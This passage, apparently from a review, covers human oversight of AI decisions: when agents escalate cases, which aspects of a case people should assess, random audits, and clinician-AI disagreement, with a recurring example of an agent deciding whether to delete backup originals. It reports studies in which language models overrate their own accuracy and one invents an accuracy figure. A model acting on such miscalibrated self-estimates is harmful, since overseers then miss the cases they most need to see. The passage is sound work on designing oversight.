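A very accurate source can add nothing if it repeats what the overseer already knows. A source can also be more useful combined with what the overseer knows than it is alone, as with the second test of the email backup. The overseer should therefore prefer someone with new evidence, such as the hosting provider, to a more experienced colleague who reads the same dashboard. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes estimating the value of the information a person has not used, across all cases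 and for a single case, so that a team can see where that person is missing something useful.

The added value is only an upper limit on what a person gains from a source, because people count shared evidence twice, as the radiologists did. Amin and colleagues calculate the effect for a person who treats all AI advice as independent of their own evidence. If the person and the AI system share little evidence, the advice helps. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI system does harm, though advice from a strong one can still help. With large overlap, the better of the two should decide alone.

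When several people are available, *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar et al., 2026) selects which of them to consult. The method predicts each person's answer from the model's probabilities and a table of that person's past errors, then asks only a group predicted to give high accuracy at low cost. Its weak point for oversight is that the predictions start from the model's own belief. If the model is confidently wrong, the method will usually predict that competent people agree with it. It also assumes that people's errors are conditionally independent of the model's.

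### When the AI system decides whether to ask

An AI agent often makes the first decision about escalation, because the overseer sees only what the agent passes on. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case, and recorded whether the model acted or handed the case to a person. From this they estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

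That figure was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models would have escalated more than half the time even at 100%. The models had no information about the consequences of errors, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could unknowingly change how often cases reach the overseer.

The models also overrated themselves in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. Training another model on worked calculations raised its share to almost 100%, even on a task it had not trained on. However, the prompt told that model how accurate it was. Without this figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. It is therefore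 easy to teach a model to calculate when to escalate, but still hard for it to know when it is likely to be wrong.

Confidence thresholds can also stop working when conditions change. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data, as with a new customer, from uncertainty caused by a changed context. Raising a threshold should make the decisions the system still handles itself more accurate. In tests on film ratings, this usually worked when data were missing. When tastes had changed over time, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings did no better than random selection. Scores based on disagreement among several models, or on how recent the ratings were, did better but didn't fully solve the problem. An agent that has seen thousands of backups on an old storage system may similarly be too confident on a new one.

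A simpler rule avoids this weakness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents ask for human confirmation before any irreversible action, such as deleting files, and also when their confidence is low or they would exceed a spending limit. Under this rule, the agent has to ask before deleting the originals, however sure it is. This protects the data only if the person checks before confirming.

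### Sending people parts of a case

An overseer can also escalate only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan et al., 2026) tested whether expected disagreement shows which parts need a person. It used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Three language models scored the papers on ten aspects, such as the evidence for their claims, their originality and their clarity, though one of the models, GPT-4.1, covered only 1,995 papers. The aim was to find which aspects a human reviewer should also assess in order to predict the reviewers' average score.

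Their formula for the value of asking a person about one aspect is, in its simplest form,

value = β² × Var(r)

Here r is the part of the human score that the AI scores don't predict, Var(r) is its variance across papers, and β is how strongly r affects the outcome. Under the method's assumptions, the value is the reduction in the prediction's average squared error, so it is the same kind of quantity as the value of a check.

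A constructed example shows why this differs from the size of the gap. Suppose that people and an AI system score three aspects of every backup:

| Aspect | AI system's score | Human score | Average gap | Var(r) | β | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder names | Always 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.9, equally often | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of files | Varies | Always 0.3 lower | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
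| Readable files | Always 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.7, equally often | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.16 |

Only the aspect with the smallest gap is worth escalating to a person, because the folder names don't affect the outcome and anyone can correct the file count by subtracting 0.3.

The next table gives the results for the papers when people assessed two aspects. Each figure is the average distance between predicted and actual scores, on a 1-to-10 scale, for one of the two main prediction methods.

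| Aspects that people assessed | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Two at random | 0.580 | 0.591 | 0.672 |
| The two with the largest β | 0.616 | 0.619 | 0.708 |
| The two with the largest predicted gap | 0.564 | 0.607 | 0.615 |
| The two with the highest value | 0.486 | 0.476 | 0.517 |
| Evidence for claims, and originality | 0.484 | 0.476 | 0.516 |
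| All ten, without AI scores | 0.481 | 0.466 | 0.497 |

Across both prediction methods, choosing the aspects with the largest predicted gap gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 higher than choosing by value. With GPT-4.1, choosing by gap was no better here than choosing at random. But a fixed pair of aspects did as well as the value formula, and when people could assess three aspects, the formula chose the same three for every paper. An organization that already knows where its AI system is weak may not need a formula.

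A version that chose different aspects for each paper did slightly worse. In a simulation where the AI system's weak spots differed by type of case, it did better once it had 500 to 1,000 past cases to learn from. An agent that handles several storage systems may be more like the simulation.

The study tests only indirectly what would happen if reviewers were asked to assess single aspects, because a language model extracted their views from reviews they had already written. The same reviews supplied the scores that the method tried to predict, which probably makes the errors look too small. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the test, using one reviewer's views to predict the average score of the others. Two aspects still gave 86% to 94% of the improvement available from all ten, but the improvement from all ten was at most 0.043 points.

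The study also used other people's opinion as its target, so it can't show whether anyone's judgment was correct. The gap was predicted before anyone had answered, and an actual disagreement about a backup might be more informative than a predicted one. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that the size of a gap is a poor guide to what people should review.

### Checking cases that nobody disputes

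The value of a check is calculated from the parties' own beliefs, so it is too low when they share an error. Suppose both assign a 0.99 probability that the backup is intact. The company will delete, and a perfect check appears to be worth 19 × 0.01 = 0.19. If only 90% of such backups are really intact, the check is worth 19 × 0.1 = 1.9, ten times as much.

Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random sample of cases a full human review, whether or not the overseer and the AI system disagree. They note that an AI system's errors tend to repeat across cases, so one review can expose a fault that affects many. For example, if a company tests one randomly chosen backup a week and 2% of backups are bad, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one bad backup in a year.

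An audit needs evidence from outside the shared source, such as a test restore. The company must also sample agreed answers at random if it wants to know how often they are wrong. It can then use the results to correct the probabilities in the calculation above.

The other safeguard is to choose in advance some factors that people will always assess. Only 2% to 4% of the reviews discussed a paper's ethics, so the formula never selected that aspect. The formula doesn't capture the value of a factor that rarely matters, even if it matters greatly when it does. Always including ethics used up one of the aspects people could assess but otherwise barely reduced accuracy. For backups, a company might always have a person confirm that the decryption key works.

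### Defer, overrule or seek a second opinion

Medical ethicists have debated what doctors should do when they disagree with an AI system's recommendation. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes three main positions and criticizes all of them. Its example is a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment.

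Some writers say the doctor should defer to the AI system. Grote and Berens argued in 2020 that this can be reasonable when the doctor and the system are equally confident, since the system was probably trained on the opinions of several experts. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor has an epistemic duty to follow a system with more knowledge. Pozzi and colleagues reply that people often exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI, and that the doctor may have information the system lacks, such as how the patient looks and what worries them. The objection about accuracy will weaken as systems improve, but the objection about missing information will remain unless the system gets that information too.

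Others want the doctor to be able to overrule the system. Pozzi and colleagues say that the European Union's AI Act, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association all call for something like this. They object that such rules don't explain when to overrule, so a doctor may reject good advice out of dislike for the system. They mention a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, where a person overrode a computerized safety system and five people were seriously injured. That system wasn't a medical AI, but the crash shows that human control can remove a safeguard. The rules require only that doctors be able to overrule the system, so doctors can follow them and still overrule it rarely.

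Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that any conflict between a doctor and a diagnostic AI system should go to a second doctor. British breast screening programmes similarly send disagreements to arbitration. Pozzi and colleagues object that some conditions, such as a clot, need prompt treatment, and that the second doctor may suggest a third option or share the first one's biases. The objection about delay is weaker when there is a safe way to wait. For example, if the disagreement is about deleting original files, keeping them for another day usually does little harm unless the disk is about to fill up.

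Kempt and Nagel's rule, which calls for a second opinion when doctor and system disagree, also misses cases in which they agree on a wrong answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this "false confirmation", because the system's agreement makes the doctor more confident in the mistake. Random audits can find such cases.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that a disagreement can be useful and need not be settled in favour of one side. A doctor who disagrees with an AI system might gather more evidence, repeat a test or choose a shorter course of treatment. They oppose any standard procedure, because disagreements have too many causes. They seem right to reject fixed rules such as "always defer". But an overseer with hundreds of cases needs some routine, and can ask whether a further check is worth doing without deciding in advance who is right. Compromise isn't always sensible either. For example, deleting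 half the originals would not be a sensible way to settle a disagreement about whether to delete them.

The doctor and the system in this case agree that there is a clot, but they may also disagree about how much risk the patient should accept, which is not only a question of fact.

### Authority when the model is more accurate

An overseer who is right less often than an AI system can still improve the result by overruling it, because some errors do more harm than others. This is one argument for letting the overseer keep that power. Suppose a good deletion gains 1, a bad one loses 19, and the AI system recommends deletion only when "intact" has a calibrated probability of 0.97. Following every recommendation gains 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.40 on average. If an overseer blocks half of the bad deletions and, by mistake, a tenth of the good ones, the average gain rises to 0.59, even though the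 overseer is right in 89% of these cases and the AI system in 97%.

Letting the overseer veto deletions helps only if the overseer has some ability to spot bad ones. If the overseer blocks a tenth of the good deletions, the veto helps only if it also stops more than 17% of the bad ones. Otherwise it does harm. A company can find out whether the veto helps by testing the deletions the overseer blocked.

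Another argument is about responsibility. A patient or customer may need an explanation from someone who can answer for the decision, and Pozzi and colleagues note that responsibility does not fall equally on the doctor and the system. Deciding how bad each outcome would be is also up to humans. A model can predict very well whether a backup is intact without having the authority to decide that losing the backup is 19 times as bad as keeping the disk full.

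The main counterargument is that human involvement eventually lowers accuracy. Amin and colleagues find in their model that if AI systems keep improving and people don't learn to use them better, the AI system will eventually do best alone. That result concerns average losses from decisions, not responsibility. It is a good reason not to make the overseer decide every case, but it doesn't show that the overseer should be unable to stop the system. An overseer can let an accurate system handle routine cases while setting the acceptable risk, ordering audits and halting irreversible actions.

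### Matching the response to the cause

The same value of K can come from a stale log, a genuine difference in evidence or a state that nobody listed, so the overseer should look for the cause before choosing a rule. The table below pairs causes with responses, based on how the rules behave and on the calculations above. Nobody has tested these pairings on people and AI systems. In the last two rows, combining the beliefs would not help.

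| Cause | What may reveal it | How to combine the beliefs | Escalation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different information | Each party can name evidence that the other lacks | Use Bayes' rule and count the base rate and any shared evidence once | Exchange the evidence first, then buy a check if its value still exceeds its cost |
| An unreliable source | Past errors, an old log or the wrong disk | Discount that source by its measured error rate, then use Dempster's rule if the sources are independent; if nobody knows which source is at fault, average the beliefs | Test the suspected source, or ask someone who does not rely on it |
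| A missing state | Sound evidence rules out every listed state | Keep the conflict visible with Smets's rule, and do not rescale it away | Ask someone who can inspect the storage, then add the missing state and start again |
| Ignorance on one side | One party has not looked, or cannot explain its figure | Give that party a vacuous belief, so that Dempster's rule leaves the other belief unchanged | Find a second informed source if the stakes justify it |
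| Different questions or definitions | The parties mean different nights, or different things by "intact" | Do not combine them yet | Agree on the question and ask both parties again |
| Different views of acceptable risk | The probabilities match but the recommended actions differ | Combining beliefs will not help | Refer the choice to the person accountable for the loss |
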